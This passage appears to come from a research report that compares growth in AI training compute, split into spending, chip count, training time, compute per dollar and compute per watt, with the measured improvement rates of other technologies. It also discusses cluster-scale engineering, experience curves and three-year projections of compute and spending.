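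They then measured how central each domain's patents are in the network of citations. A patent is central if many chains of citations between other patents pass through it. To compare patents from different years and fields, the researchers ranked each one against randomly rearranged versions of the network, on a scale from 0 to 1. Finally, they used the 30 measured domains to find a formula that converts average centrality into an improvement rate:

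predicted log rate = e^(6.22 × average centrality − 4.97) × a statistical correction

Without the correction, a centrality of 0.5 gives a log rate of 0.15 and a centrality of 0.6 gives 0.29, so a small difference in centrality nearly doubles the predicted rate.

The average predicted improvement rate is 19% a year, and 83% of the domains are below 25%. The slowest is mechanical hair removal and skin treatment at 1.9%, and the fastest is the management of networks that connect users' computers to servers, at 228.8%. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives a range of 2% to 216% for a later version of the study, in which a different software domain is fastest. These percentages are log rates too, because the researchers trained the formula on the slopes from the MIT series. A log rate of 2.288 would make performance grow 9.9-fold a year, while an ordinary increase of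 228.8% would make it grow 3.3-fold.

The formula alone is not enough evidence for rates that high. The fastest measured domain has a log rate of 0.651, but the formula predicts higher rates for 11 of the 50 largest patent domains, mostly in software and communications. Singh and colleagues note that long performance records for software barely exist, so the formula is least tested in the fields where its predictions are highest.

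The method is also imprecise for technologies whose rates are known. Triulzi and Magee list predictions from a close variant of the formula next to the measured rates for 30 domains. Nine of the predictions are wrong by more than a factor of two, even though the formula was fitted to those same domains. For electronic computation, the predicted log rate is 1.02 and the measured one is 0.33. Patent-based predictions may help separate fast fields from slow ones, but they're a weak basis for judging whether AI hardware improves faster or slower than a particular technology.

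### Where output and spending appear

All three collections keep the amount people make or spend apart from the rate of improvement. Magee and colleagues use cumulative production, revenue and the number of patents as "effort variables", which they compare with performance but do not include in it. In the patent study, the rate comes from citations, and neither sales nor budgets enter the formula. The Santa Fe database has production figures, but Nagy and colleagues use them only as a possible explanation for falling costs. (Whether higher production actually causes costs to fall is a separate question.)

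The production figures show how different the results would be if total output counted as improvement. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) lists growth in production alongside the change in cost for 51 technologies from this database. (Milk and cars are exceptions, with a measure of performance in place of cost.) As in the spending identity, the log rates add up, so production plus unit cost gives the growth in spending:

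| Technology | Log rate of production | Log rate of unit cost | Implied log rate of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 0.590 | −0.593 | −0.003 |
| Transistors | 0.585 | −0.498 | 0.087 |
| DRAM | 0.626 | −0.446 | 0.180 |
| Solar panels | 0.315 | −0.121 | 0.194 |
| Wind turbines | 0.336 | −0.038 | 0.298 |

The spending figures are approximate because some of the unit costs are actually prices, but the differences between technologies are large. The number of transistors made each year grew at a log rate of 0.585, or 1.8x a year, and falling costs account for 85% of that growth. Wind turbine production grew at a log rate of 0.336, and falling costs account for only 11% of that. If total output counted as improvement, wind turbines would appear to have improved about nine times as fast as they do in the database, and nearly as fast as processor chips in the MIT series.

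Growth in training compute belongs with the production figures, although it measures what one developer buys for a single model rather than what an industry produces. Growth in compute per dollar belongs with the falling costs, which the Santa Fe researchers count as progress.

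## Placing each part of compute growth beside the recorded technologies

The MIT and Santa Fe rates mostly measure performance per unit of money, mass or volume, so they are comparable only with parts of compute growth that do the same. A part that would rise if a developer bought more of last year's chips, or ran them for longer, measures the size of the developer's effort and is not comparable.

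| Part | Growth per year | Log rate | Comparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | 4.4–5x | 1.48–1.61 | No | Rises when a developer spends more |
| Spending | 2.4–3.5x | 0.88–1.25 | No | It is an input |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 0.52 | No | More units of the same product |
| Training time | 1.53x | 0.43 | No | The same chips work for longer |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 0.34 | Only with per-device metrics | A chip can be faster because it is bigger or costs more |
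| Utilization | 1.1x | 0.10 | In principle | A ratio, but poorly measured and limited to 100% |
| Compute per dollar | 1.4x | 0.34 | Yes | Performance divided by cost |
| Compute per watt | 1.34x | 0.29 | Yes | Performance divided by power |

The log rates in this table do not add up to a total, because some parts overlap. Faster chips, for example, raise speed per chip, compute per dollar and compute per watt at once.

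Total training compute has grown at a log rate more than twice that of optical telecommunication, which at 0.651 is the fastest of MIT's 30 technologies. Even the lowest growth within the 90% interval that Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives for the years after 2018, 3.6x a year, is a log rate of 1.28. Compute per dollar has improved about 3.5 times as fast as watts per dollar for solar panels, which MIT puts at a log rate of 0.095. Comparing total compute with that solar rate gives a ratio of 16 or 17, but this counts growth in spending as improvement. Total compute can fairly be compared with total solar panel production, which grew at a log rate of 0.315 in the Santa Fe data, about a fifth of the rate for training compute.

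The number of chips and training time are easier to mistake for technical progress, because their growth rates are within the normal range for a technology. The number of chips, with a growth rate of 0.52, would rank second among the MIT technologies, behind only optical telecommunication. Training time would rank fifth, just below memory chips.

Speed per chip can be compared with the seven MIT metrics that measure the output of a single device or connection. Its log rate of 0.34 is close to the rates for transistors per processor die (0.363) and computations per second (0.330), so individual AI chips have improved at about the same pace as earlier computing hardware. The result depends on which chips we include and how we rate their speed. Pilz and colleagues cite growth of 1.28x a year (a log rate of 0.25) for AI chips in general at 32-bit precision. Their own figure for chips in leading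 supercomputers at 16-bit precision is 1.6x a year (a log rate of 0.47). The comparison with transistors per die is also inexact because a Blackwell GPU contains two dies.

Buying more chips does not raise utilization, so growth in utilization counts in principle as technical improvement. Growth of 1.1x a year would match the rate for solar panels, but the evidence for any growth is weak, and at that rate utilization would rise from GPT-4's 33% to its ceiling of 100% in less than 12 years. It therefore makes more sense to treat utilization as a temporary addition to growth in compute per dollar than as a separate technology. The log growth rates of the two add up to 0.43, about the same as for memory chips, but only while utilization keeps rising.

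### Compute per watt

Electricity is a limited resource for data centres, so computing speed per watt also meets the rule, although none of the 30 MIT metrics divides by power. Pilz and colleagues divided the peak 16-bit speed of each leading AI supercomputer by the power its data centre needs, including cooling and power-conversion losses. This ratio grew 1.34x a year from 2019 to 2025 (90% interval: 1.25x to 1.43x), so the same computing speed needed about 25% less power each year.

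Most of the efficiency gain came from new chips. Efficiency jumped each time a new generation became available, while improvements in cooling and power distribution added less than 5% a year. If an owner had not reported a system's power needs, Pilz and colleagues estimated them from the number and type of chips, assuming that chips always account for the same share of the computing equipment's power. Efficiency gains in the rest of that equipment would not show up in those estimates.

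Two other trends are slightly slower. Pilz and colleagues calculate that the most efficient machines in the Top500, a ranking of conventional supercomputers, improved 1.31x a year from 2013 to 2023. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates 1.28x a year for GPUs used in machine learning from 2010 to 2024.

The growth in supercomputer performance can also be split into power and speed per watt, because performance is the product of the two. The power needs of the leading systems grew 1.9x a year, doubling about every 13 months, and speed per watt grew 1.34x a year. Together these give the 2.5x annual growth in performance. Speed per watt had a log share of 31%, almost the same as the 30% for performance per dollar. These shares should not be added, because both measure largely the same improvement in chips.

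### Where compute per dollar and per watt rank

Adding each measure separately to Triulzi and Magee's list of 30 technologies gives these positions:

| Measure | Growth per year | Log rate | Position | Nearest technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar, average purchase, 2023–2025 | 1.49x | 0.40 | 5th | Memory chips (0.432), 3D printing (0.376) |
| Compute per dollar, long-run estimate | 1.4x | 0.34 | 9th | LED lighting (0.362), electronic computation (0.330) |
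| Compute per dollar, Epoch AI's previous estimate | 1.37x | 0.315 | 11th | Magnetic storage (0.319), genome sequencing (0.293) |
| Compute per watt, leading supercomputers | 1.34x | 0.29 | 11th–12th | Level with genome sequencing (0.293) |
| Compute per watt, GPUs | 1.28x | 0.25 | 13th | Optical storage (0.271), photolithography (0.240) |

Compute per dollar would rank ninth at its long-run growth rate of 1.4x a year. The plausible range for that rate is 1.3x to 1.5x, which would put it anywhere from thirteenth to fifth. The 2023–2025 trend is even less certain, with a 90% interval of 1.36x to 1.66x a year, which would put it anywhere from eleventh to second.

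These positions shift easily because seven technologies have log rates between 0.293 and 0.376. The comparison with the median technology is more stable. The median log rate of the 30 technologies is about 0.15, which means performance doubles every 4.7 years. Compute per dollar doubles about every two years at the long-run rate, and across the plausible range its log rate is 1.8 to 2.7 times the median.

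Nine of the MIT metrics have dollars in the denominator, which makes them the closest match to compute per dollar. Among them, compute per dollar would rank fourth, behind optical telecommunication, MRI scanners and 3D printing and just ahead of genome sequencing. Its plausible range covers only third to fifth place. But the rates for MRI scanners and 3D printing come from six and five measurements, respectively, so their exact order means little.

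Compute per dollar has an even steadier rank in the Santa Fe records. In Farmer and Lafond's list of 53 improving technologies, the five fastest have log rates from 0.84 (DNA sequencing) down to 0.36 (laser diodes), and the sixth is polyester fibre, at only 0.12. Compute per dollar would be sixth at any rate between 0.12 and 0.36, and fifth at 0.40. The median of the 53 is only about 0.07, but most of them are chemicals and metals, so being several times faster than the median is less impressive than it sounds. Transistors (0.50) and DRAM (0.45) are a more demanding comparison, and both became cheaper faster than AI computing has.

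These ranks are all based on arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew 8% a year, which is a log rate of 0.08, or about 0.10 after adjusting for inflation. That is close to the rates for batteries and solar panels. The same chips can therefore rank among the fastest-improving technologies or in the slower half, depending on whether a program is limited by arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth.

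A three-year series such as the 2023–2025 trend is also weak evidence compared with the MIT records, which span 14 to 125 years. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily, and their data allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. Their fitted line implies that a technology improving at 0.40 a year has yearly changes with a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the changes are independent, the standard error over a little less than three years is about 0.2, so the long-run rate could easily be 0.2 or 0.6. The same calculation gives a standard error of about 0.1 for the nine years between Nvidia's P100 and GB300.

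### Mistakes that produce the wrong rank

A trend has only one log rate, but people can describe it with several other numbers. Each of the numbers below is a correct description of 49% growth a year, but only the natural logarithm belongs on the MIT scale:

| Number used | Value | Apparent rank |
|---|---|---|
| Natural logarithm of 1.49 | 0.40 | 5th |
| Percentage increase, as a decimal | 0.49 | 3rd |
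| Doublings per year (1 / 1.7 years) | 0.59 | 2nd |
| Orders of magnitude per year | 0.17 | 14th |
| Growth factor | 1.49 | 1st |

Epoch AI's dashboard can show growth as a yearly factor, a doubling time or orders of magnitude, so it is easy to copy a number in the wrong unit, and the mistake can be hard to notice. For example, the dashboard shows training compute growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, which looks only slightly faster than the 0.651 for optical telecommunication, but the two figures are in different units. Converted to the same unit as the 0.651, the growth of training compute is 1.61, or 2.5 times as fast.

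The MIT papers print log rates as percentages, which can also put technologies in the wrong order. The ordinary annual increase for MRI scanners was 61%, higher than the 49% for AI chips, but the log rate is printed as 47.5%, which makes MRI scanners look slightly slower. MIT News gives two rates for Moore's law on one page, 36.5% in a chart caption and 42% in a quotation from Magee. The first is probably a log rate and the second an ordinary increase, since a log rate of 0.365 means growth of 44% a year, which is close to 42%.

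The cost of a transistor fell by 39% a year, a log rate of 0.50, so a dollar bought 65% more transistors each year. AI computing per dollar rose more slowly, by 49% a year, which is equivalent to a 33% annual fall in the cost of computing. Comparing the 39% fall directly with the 49% rise would wrongly suggest that AI chips improved faster.

Comparisons can also go wrong when the units match but the kinds of data differ. The 49% describes the average dollar spent, while the MIT rates describe record-setting products. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e, which first appears in the third quarter of 2024, offers more performance per dollar than any other chip. A record-only series would therefore leave out Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, which came later and scored lower but caused most of the growth in the average. It would show no increase in performance per dollar after late 2024, partly because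 of the low price assigned to Google's chips.

Epoch AI's older series for the best-value GPU each month is closer to the MIT method, and its log rate of 0.23 would rank fourteenth. Comparing the P100 with the GB300 gives ninth place at 16-bit precision, or fifth when counting the GB300's extra 4-bit speed. An average over purchases is more comparable to the Santa Fe records, many of which are also averages of the costs observed over a year.

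Rates predicted from patents are not a suitable scale either, because they are not measurements. The fastest prediction that MIT News reports is 216% a year. On that scale, growth in total training compute would look unexceptional, slower than the improvement in some kinds of software. If the 216% is a log rate, it equals growth of 8.7x a year, and it is more than three times the fastest measured rate. Even for the 30 technologies with measured rates, using the predictions changes the ranking. Compute per dollar, at 0.40, would fall from fifth place to seventh, partly because processor chips have a predicted rate of 0.436 and a measured rate of 0.363.

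### Published comparisons

Several works compare AI compute growth with other technologies, but they use Moore's law or the spread of products instead of the MIT or Santa Fe rates. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* compares growth of about 4x a year in training compute with peak growth in mobile phone adoption (2x, 1980–1987), solar capacity installation (1.5x, 2001–2010) and human genome sequencing (3.3x, 2008–2015). All four figures are yearly growth factors, and Epoch AI calls them "technological expansions", not improvements in performance. They also measure the same kind of quantity if the genome figure is the number sequenced.

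These figures are misleading only if used as improvement rates. The 1.5x for solar energy is almost the same as the 1.49x for AI chips, but it measures growth in the capacity people installed. Watts per dollar improved about 1.10x a year. The figure for genome sequencing is 3.3x, while sequencing per dollar improved 2.3x a year in Farmer and Lafond's data.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) uses consistent units, but it compares a total, training compute, with a per-unit measure, microprocessor efficiency. It describes Moore's law as a doubling in the efficiency of microprocessors every two years, and reports that the compute used to train leading AI systems doubled every six months. The arithmetic is sound, since the corresponding log rates, 0.35 and 1.39 per year, also differ by a factor of four. The paper interprets the gap as growth in "the complexity of AI systems"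 far outpacing efficiency gains, but higher spending explains most of it.

Two other works separate hardware from spending before combining them. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) divides OpenAI's compute trend into hardware efficiency and "money/parallelization". It uses the original Moore's law for hardware, so the split depends on an assumed rate of improvement rather than measured chip prices.

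*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5x a year for six decades. This is a log rate of 0.41, at the top of the plausible range for AI chips, but it covers computing hardware in general over a much longer period. The paper multiplies the 1.5x by growth in investment and improvement in algorithms to get about 10x a year for "effective compute", which counts savings from better algorithms as if they were extra operations. With algorithms improving 3x a year, the total implies that investment grows about 2.2x a year. The 10x is a log rate of 2.30, of which only 0.41 is compute per dollar. The algorithmic part is also a ratio, but it is not part of the growth in training compute.

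*From AGI to ASI* also makes a unit mistake when it describes the 3x yearly improvement in algorithms as about twice the rate of Moore's law, apparently because 3 is twice Moore's law's 1.5x a year. On a log scale, twice the rate of 1.5x growth is 2.25x a year, and 3x growth is 2.7 times as fast as 1.5x growth.

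## Deciding whether larger training runs are themselves technical progress

One objection to leaving spending out of these comparisons is that today's largest runs required engineering methods that nobody had in 2018, so money alone could not have produced them.

### Making 100,000 chips train one model

A frontier model is too big for one chip's memory, so engineers divide it among many. Chips in the same rack share the work of each large multiplication, and different groups of chips hold different layers of the network. Together, thousands of chips hold one complete copy of the model, called a replica. A large run has several replicas, each training on its own share of the examples. After every step, which takes about 20 seconds at Meta, the replicas combine their adjustments so they all continue with the same weights.

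This constant exchange needs a fast network. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Meta designed to connect more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. A message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack, so Meta's engineers keep each replica inside one building and let only the exchange between replicas cross to another. They also had to replace the standard communication software with their own version, which shortened the training steps of Meta's Llama 4 models by up to 12% and made start-up on 96,000 GPUs up to 11 times faster. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that even in a run on up to 4,096 GPUs, communication limited training more than the chips' peak speed did.

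Large clusters also break down often. In ordinary training, one failed GPU stops all the others until the run restarts from its last saved state. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, found that about 32,000 GPUs still spent 95–97% of their time training. With 100,000, a failure occurred every 18 minutes and recovery took 10 minutes, which left only 44% of the time for training. Their method restarts only the replica with the broken GPU while the others keep training. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the interruption to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

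Google has simulated even larger clusters. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) assumes that each chip fails about once a year and that the system takes tens of seconds to adjust. With standard methods that can continue on fewer chips after a failure, the share of useful work falls from 88% with 150,000 chips to 40% with 2.4 million. If the chips work in 16 groups that don't wait for each other, the share falls only from 99% to 86%. These figures are simulated, and the real experiments with the method used thousands of chips.

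Developers have also started to train single models across several sites. According to *Multicluster training*, a researcher's online notes, OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several neighbouring buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company built a dedicated fibre network between its new data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta because large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space at any one site.

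### Holding the budget fixed

All of this is technical progress, but it raises the amount a developer can usefully spend on one model, and training compute rises only if someone then spends more. One way to separate technical improvement from spending is to hold the budget fixed and see what still improves.

GPT-4's training cost about $40 million. If compute per dollar grew 1.4x a year, the same money would have bought 3.2 times as much compute three and a half years later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra used about 48 times as much compute as GPT-4, so spending would have had to grow 15-fold to account for the rest. That is plausible, because a frontier run now costs about $500 million, or 12 times as much as GPT-4's.

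Better recovery from failures would hardly help a developer who still had GPT-4's budget. Blackwell GPUs are eight times as fast as the A100s that OpenAI used, so about 3,000 of them could do the work of 25,000 A100s in the same time. Ordinary recovery methods already work well on clusters of about 3,000 GPUs.

For a developer with more money, the benefit is much larger. The results from Salpekar and colleagues show how much useful work each cluster does:

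| Cluster | Share of time spent training | Equivalent number of chips that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 GPUs, ordinary recovery | 96% | 31,000 |
| 100,000 GPUs, ordinary recovery | 44% | 44,000 |
| 100,000 GPUs, one replica restarts at a time | 80% | 80,000 |

With ordinary recovery, going from 32,000 to 100,000 GPUs yields only 1.4 times as much useful work. The new method raises this to 2.6 times. Better recovery therefore gives a developer that already owns 100,000 GPUs 1.8 times as much compute per dollar, but it would give one with 32,000 at most 4% more.

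The result of the fixed-budget test therefore depends on the budget. At a modest budget, nearly all the improvement comes from cheaper computing, while at a very large one, cluster engineering matters too. But even with the new method, each GPU in the larger cluster does 17% less useful work than in the smaller one. The engineering recovers only part of the useful work per GPU lost by scaling up, and the measured trend in compute per dollar includes only the net effect. This may be one reason utilization has risen only about 1.1x a year despite so much work on it.

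Engineering also probably wasn't always a tighter limit than money. Machines with tens of thousands of chips existed well before anyone used that many to train a model. Pilz and colleagues note that China's Tianhe-2 had 48,000 AI chips in 2013, more than Summit had in 2019. These machines ran scientific programs, so a training run lasting months might not have worked on them. But a buyer with enough money could have bought much of the hardware years before AI developers spent that much.

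### Is a training run a device or a purchase?

A second argument for counting scale as technical progress is that excluding larger AI clusters can seem inconsistent with the technology datasets. Several of the MIT metrics measure the output of a whole device, such as an aircraft, regardless of its cost.

Companies describe their clusters as single machines. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager calls the linked data centres a "virtual supercomputer" and says they run one job on millions of pieces of hardware. This description is partly accurate, because the chips in a training run depend on each other in a way that a firm's trucks don't.

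But treating the cluster as a device doesn't justify using the growth rate of training compute. The MIT metric for aircraft is passenger-miles per hour, which doesn't depend on how many hours an aircraft flies. The equivalent for a cluster is its speed, whereas training compute also depends on the length of the run. The leading AI supercomputers became 2.5x faster each year, a log rate of 0.92. That would still be higher than the rate for any of the 30 MIT technologies, but it is well below the 1.48 to 1.61 for training compute.

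Treating a cluster as a single device also creates other problems. If a cluster is a device because its parts are connected and do one job, a wind farm is arguably a device too, and its capacity rises with every turbine. It is also unclear where one cluster ends. When Microsoft connects two sites, the device could double in size in a day, although no chip has become faster or cheaper. An aircraft has clearer limits because its manufacturer designs it as a unit and sells it at one price. The nearest equivalent in a data centre is a rack of up to 72 GPUs, and developers build larger clusters mainly by buying more racks.

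If a training run is a purchase, only what the developer gets for each dollar can improve, and the comparison is with other technologies measured in dollars. Treating a run this way is closer to the purpose of the MIT collection. In a presentation on technical performance, Magee (2007) prefers metrics that involve a trade-off, such as watts per kilogram or bits per second per dollar, because they best reflect economic and social impact. The presentation also leaves out diffusion, the spread of a technology into wider use. The later dataset includes a few per-device metrics despite the preference for trade-offs, but they are a weak reason to add another exception.

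### How the TOP500 split faster processors from larger machines

Supercomputer researchers faced the same question long before AI developers built large clusters. Since 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations, known as the Linpack test. The list counts each supercomputer as one device, however many processors it contains, but its editors split the growth in speed into two parts to explain it.

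In *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) found that supercomputer performance grew 1.91x a year until 2008, faster than they expected from Moore's law. They suspected that the machines were also getting bigger, and checked this by counting processors in new systems without GPUs or other special chips. The number of processors per machine had grown 1.29x a year and the speed of each processor 1.45x. After 2008, overall performance growth fell to 1.55x a year.

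| Machines | Period | Total speed, growth per year | Processors or chips per machine | Speed of each | Log share of faster processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 | To 2008 | 1.91x | 1.29x | 1.45x | 59% |
| TOP500 | 2008–2015 | 1.55x | 1.07x | 1.45x | 85% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.6x | About 50% |

Separating the two factors shows that growth slowed because the machines almost stopped getting bigger, while processors kept improving at the same rate. From the total alone, a reader might have concluded that processor technology was failing. Total performance rose about 1,000-fold in 11 years at the earlier rate, and would rise only about 100-fold over the same period at the later rate. The shares are approximate because the growth in total speed comes from the whole list and the other two figures come from a subset, but in both periods the two factors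 multiply to nearly the measured total.

The table also suggests that AI supercomputers have grown so much faster than conventional ones did after 2008 mainly because their chip counts grew faster. The number of chips per machine grew 1.6x a year instead of 1.07x, while the speed of each chip grew 1.6x instead of 1.45x, so chip count accounts for about 80% of the difference on a log scale. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the conventional figures are speeds achieved on Linpack with 64-bit numbers, whereas the AI figures are peak speeds at 16 bits.

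Pilz and colleagues compare the 2.5x annual growth for AI supercomputers with 1.45x for the top machine on the TOP500 list from 1994 to 2023. They attribute the gap to specialised chips and to faster growth in investment, because governments paid for most conventional supercomputers and raised their budgets slowly. The 1.45x figure comes from *Green HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2024), which gives an average doubling time of 1.87 years.

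That rate, 1.45x a year, is too low for the whole period. The top machine in 1993 performed 59.7 billion FLOP/s, and TOP500 (2026) lists the current leader, China's LineShine, at 2.198 × 10¹⁸. Performance therefore grew 37-million-fold in 33 years, or 1.7x a year. At 1.45x a year, the increase would have been only about 210,000-fold. Benhari and colleagues found a clear slowdown in 2013, and the top machine has since grown about 1.4x a year, so their figure fits the recent period much better. AI supercomputers grew considerably faster than either rate.

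### Whether spending makes chips better

A third argument is that spending and compute per dollar are different quantities but not independent ones. When developers buy more chips, manufacturers gain experience, build larger factories and can afford more research. If this makes chips cheaper, spending has caused some of the improvement in compute per dollar.

The usual model for this effect is Wright's law, after the engineer Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aircraft in 1936. It relates the cost of one unit to the total number ever made:

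unit cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by a fraction of 1 − 2^(−w) (*Wright meets Markowitz*, 2017), so a larger exponent w means that costs fall faster with experience. Basnet and Magee point out that Wright studied improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, not from new designs. Later researchers applied the formula to whole industries, where both kinds of improvement occur.

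If production grows at a steady rate, there is a simple way to find the exponent. Suppose cumulative production grows at a log rate g and unit cost falls at a log rate m. Production then doubles every 0.693/g years, and in that time the logarithm of cost falls by 0.693 × m/g. This is what Wright's law predicts if

w = m / g

This formula is Sahal's relation, which Devendra Sahal derived in 1979. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, so g is 0.92. Performance per dollar grew 1.49x a year from 2023 to 2025, so m is 0.40. Dividing the unrounded m by the unrounded g gives an exponent of 0.44, which means that computing becomes about 26% cheaper each time cumulative capacity doubles. With the long-run improvement rate of 1.4x a year, the exponent would be 0.37 and the saving 22%.

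These results are in the normal range for other technologies. The production and cost figures in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* imply that each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by about 45% for transistors, 23% for solar panels and 8% for wind turbines. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into space falls 0.34% for every 1% increase in the total payload launched, or about 21% per doubling.

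However, the exponent of 0.44 for AI chips doesn't show that production caused the improvement. Capacity sold equals spending multiplied by capacity per dollar, so its growth rate of 0.92 already includes the 0.40 from better price-performance. The exponent is 0.40 divided by 0.92, which is the share of capacity growth, in log terms, that came from better price-performance. It would be the same if manufacturers had learned nothing from production and chips had improved for unrelated reasons.

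### Why the data cannot separate experience from time

The main alternative to Wright's law is a generalised form of Moore's law, in which costs fall at a constant rate each year, however much the industry produces. If capacity grows steadily at 2.5x a year, it doubles 1.32 times a year. A 26% fall in cost with each doubling is then equivalent to a 33% fall each year, so both laws predict the same costs at every date. Their predictions differ only if growth in production changes. If that growth slowed to 1.5x a year, Wright's law with an exponent of 0.44 would predict that performance per dollar grows only 1.19x a year, while Moore's law would still predict 1.49x.

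AI chip sales surged in 2023 and then grew more slowly. In principle, this change could help show whether price-performance improved because of production or would have improved on the same dates anyway. But the price-performance trend for those years depends mostly on Blackwell, and one generation of chips is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

Much longer records have the same problem. Nagy and colleagues tested the two laws on 62 technologies by fitting each formula to early data and predicting later costs. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which made the laws nearly impossible to tell apart. A formula that combined production and time fitted the past well but predicted so badly that they removed it from the comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological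 progress?* reports a similar result. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and the two laws were usually wrong in the same direction.

Magee and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by using patents to measure the effort put into a technology. Performance followed an exponential trend over time in all 28 of their technologies, but in nine of them, where patenting had been irregular, it was only weakly related to the number of patents. They concluded that Moore's law better describes long-term change across many designs, while experience curves may suit a single design made in one factory. This is weaker evidence against Wright's law than it seems, because the law concerns production, and they examined production data for only one technology, integrated circuits.

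Wartime production provides a better test. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, studied US military manufacturing in the Second World War, when orders depended mainly on the war and not on falling prices. Production rose and then fell, so it did not simply increase with time, according to a seminar summary from INET Oxford, an economics institute. Experience and general technical progress contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs.

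The split found for wartime ships and aircraft may not hold for AI chips, partly because so much of the improvement in chips comes from new designs. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) notes that a formula that treats production as the only cause of falling costs also credits production with any savings from research. But chip sales help pay for research, so spending could improve chips even if nobody learned from manufacturing them.

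If the wartime result did apply, it would give spending more of the credit for compute growth. Suppose that, in log terms, spending accounts for 75% of the growth and compute per dollar for 25%. If half the improvement in compute per dollar resulted from higher production, spending would be responsible for about 88% of the growth. Technical improvement also increases spending, since cheaper computing and better cluster engineering give developers reasons to spend more. The budget for one training run has only a small effect on the chip industry. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, for all purposes.

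The split between spending and compute per dollar describes the growth in compute without establishing its causes. If spending has a log share of 75%, larger budgets account for three quarters of the growth in log compute. Had budgets stayed the same, compute might have grown at less than a quarter of its actual log rate, because chips might have improved more slowly.

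## Projecting compute growth from its two parts

Forecasting training compute with a single growth rate assumes that spending and compute per dollar will both keep growing as they have. But growth in compute per dollar depends on engineers continuing to improve chips, while growth in spending depends on developers finding more money, chips and electricity.

The four cases below cover three years from September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. They start from that model's training compute, 10²⁷ FLOP, and from $500 million, a typical cost for a frontier run in 2026. All four assume that price-performance keeps growing 49% a year.

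| Case | Spending per year | Compute per year | Compute after three years | Cost of a run by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 5x trend continues | 3.4x | 5x | 125-fold | $19 billion |
| The 5x trend continues, but runs stop getting longer | 2.4x | 3.6x | 46-fold | $7 billion |
| Spending doubles every year | 2x | 3.0x | 26-fold | $4 billion |
| Spending stays flat | 1x | 1.49x | 3.3-fold | $0.5 billion |

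In the first two rows, the spending figure is the growth in compute divided by 1.49. The highest result is 38 times the lowest, and the whole difference comes from spending. Uncertainty about chips matters much less. If their price-performance grew only 1.3x a year, the bottom of its plausible long-run range, three years of flat spending would yield 2.2 times as much compute instead of 3.3 times.

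### The limit on training time

Part of the growth in spending comes from longer training runs. In a sample of 38 large language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4x a year (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x). This growth has a limit, because chips and algorithms improve while a run is in progress. A developer who starts later can use the improved versions and may finish on the same day with a better model.

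A simple model shows where the limit lies. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed finishing date. Starting earlier adds computing time, but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and algorithms together improve at a log rate g, a run of L years is worth an amount proportional to L × e^(−g × L). That amount is largest when

L = 1 / g

Epoch AI assumes that price-performance improves 1.35x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, which are log rates of 0.30 and 1.10, or 1.40 combined. The longest worthwhile run is then 1 / 1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training time keeps growing 1.4x a year, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

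Growing budgets could shorten the limit, since a developer who waits can also afford more chips. If spending doubled every year, the same formula would give 5.7 months. Epoch AI leaves budget growth out because it thinks developers can add newly bought chips to a run already under way.

The limit may be further off than 2027, judging by GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI trained it on 100,000 Blackwell GPUs at 40% utilization, the run took less than four months. If training time then grew 1.4x a year, it would not reach 8.6 months until early 2029.

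When runs stop getting longer, compute growth will fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year unless developers add chips faster. The 46-fold increase in the table assumes that runs stop getting longer immediately. If they stopped in May 2027, the increase would be about 57-fold. To keep up 5x growth with runs of constant length, developers would have to make their training clusters five times as fast every year. The record for computing capacity at one site has grown only 3.3x a year, and Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to grow faster through 2028.

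### Company budgets and the cost of one run

The total computing budgets of the leading developers have grown about as fast as the 5x trend requires. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

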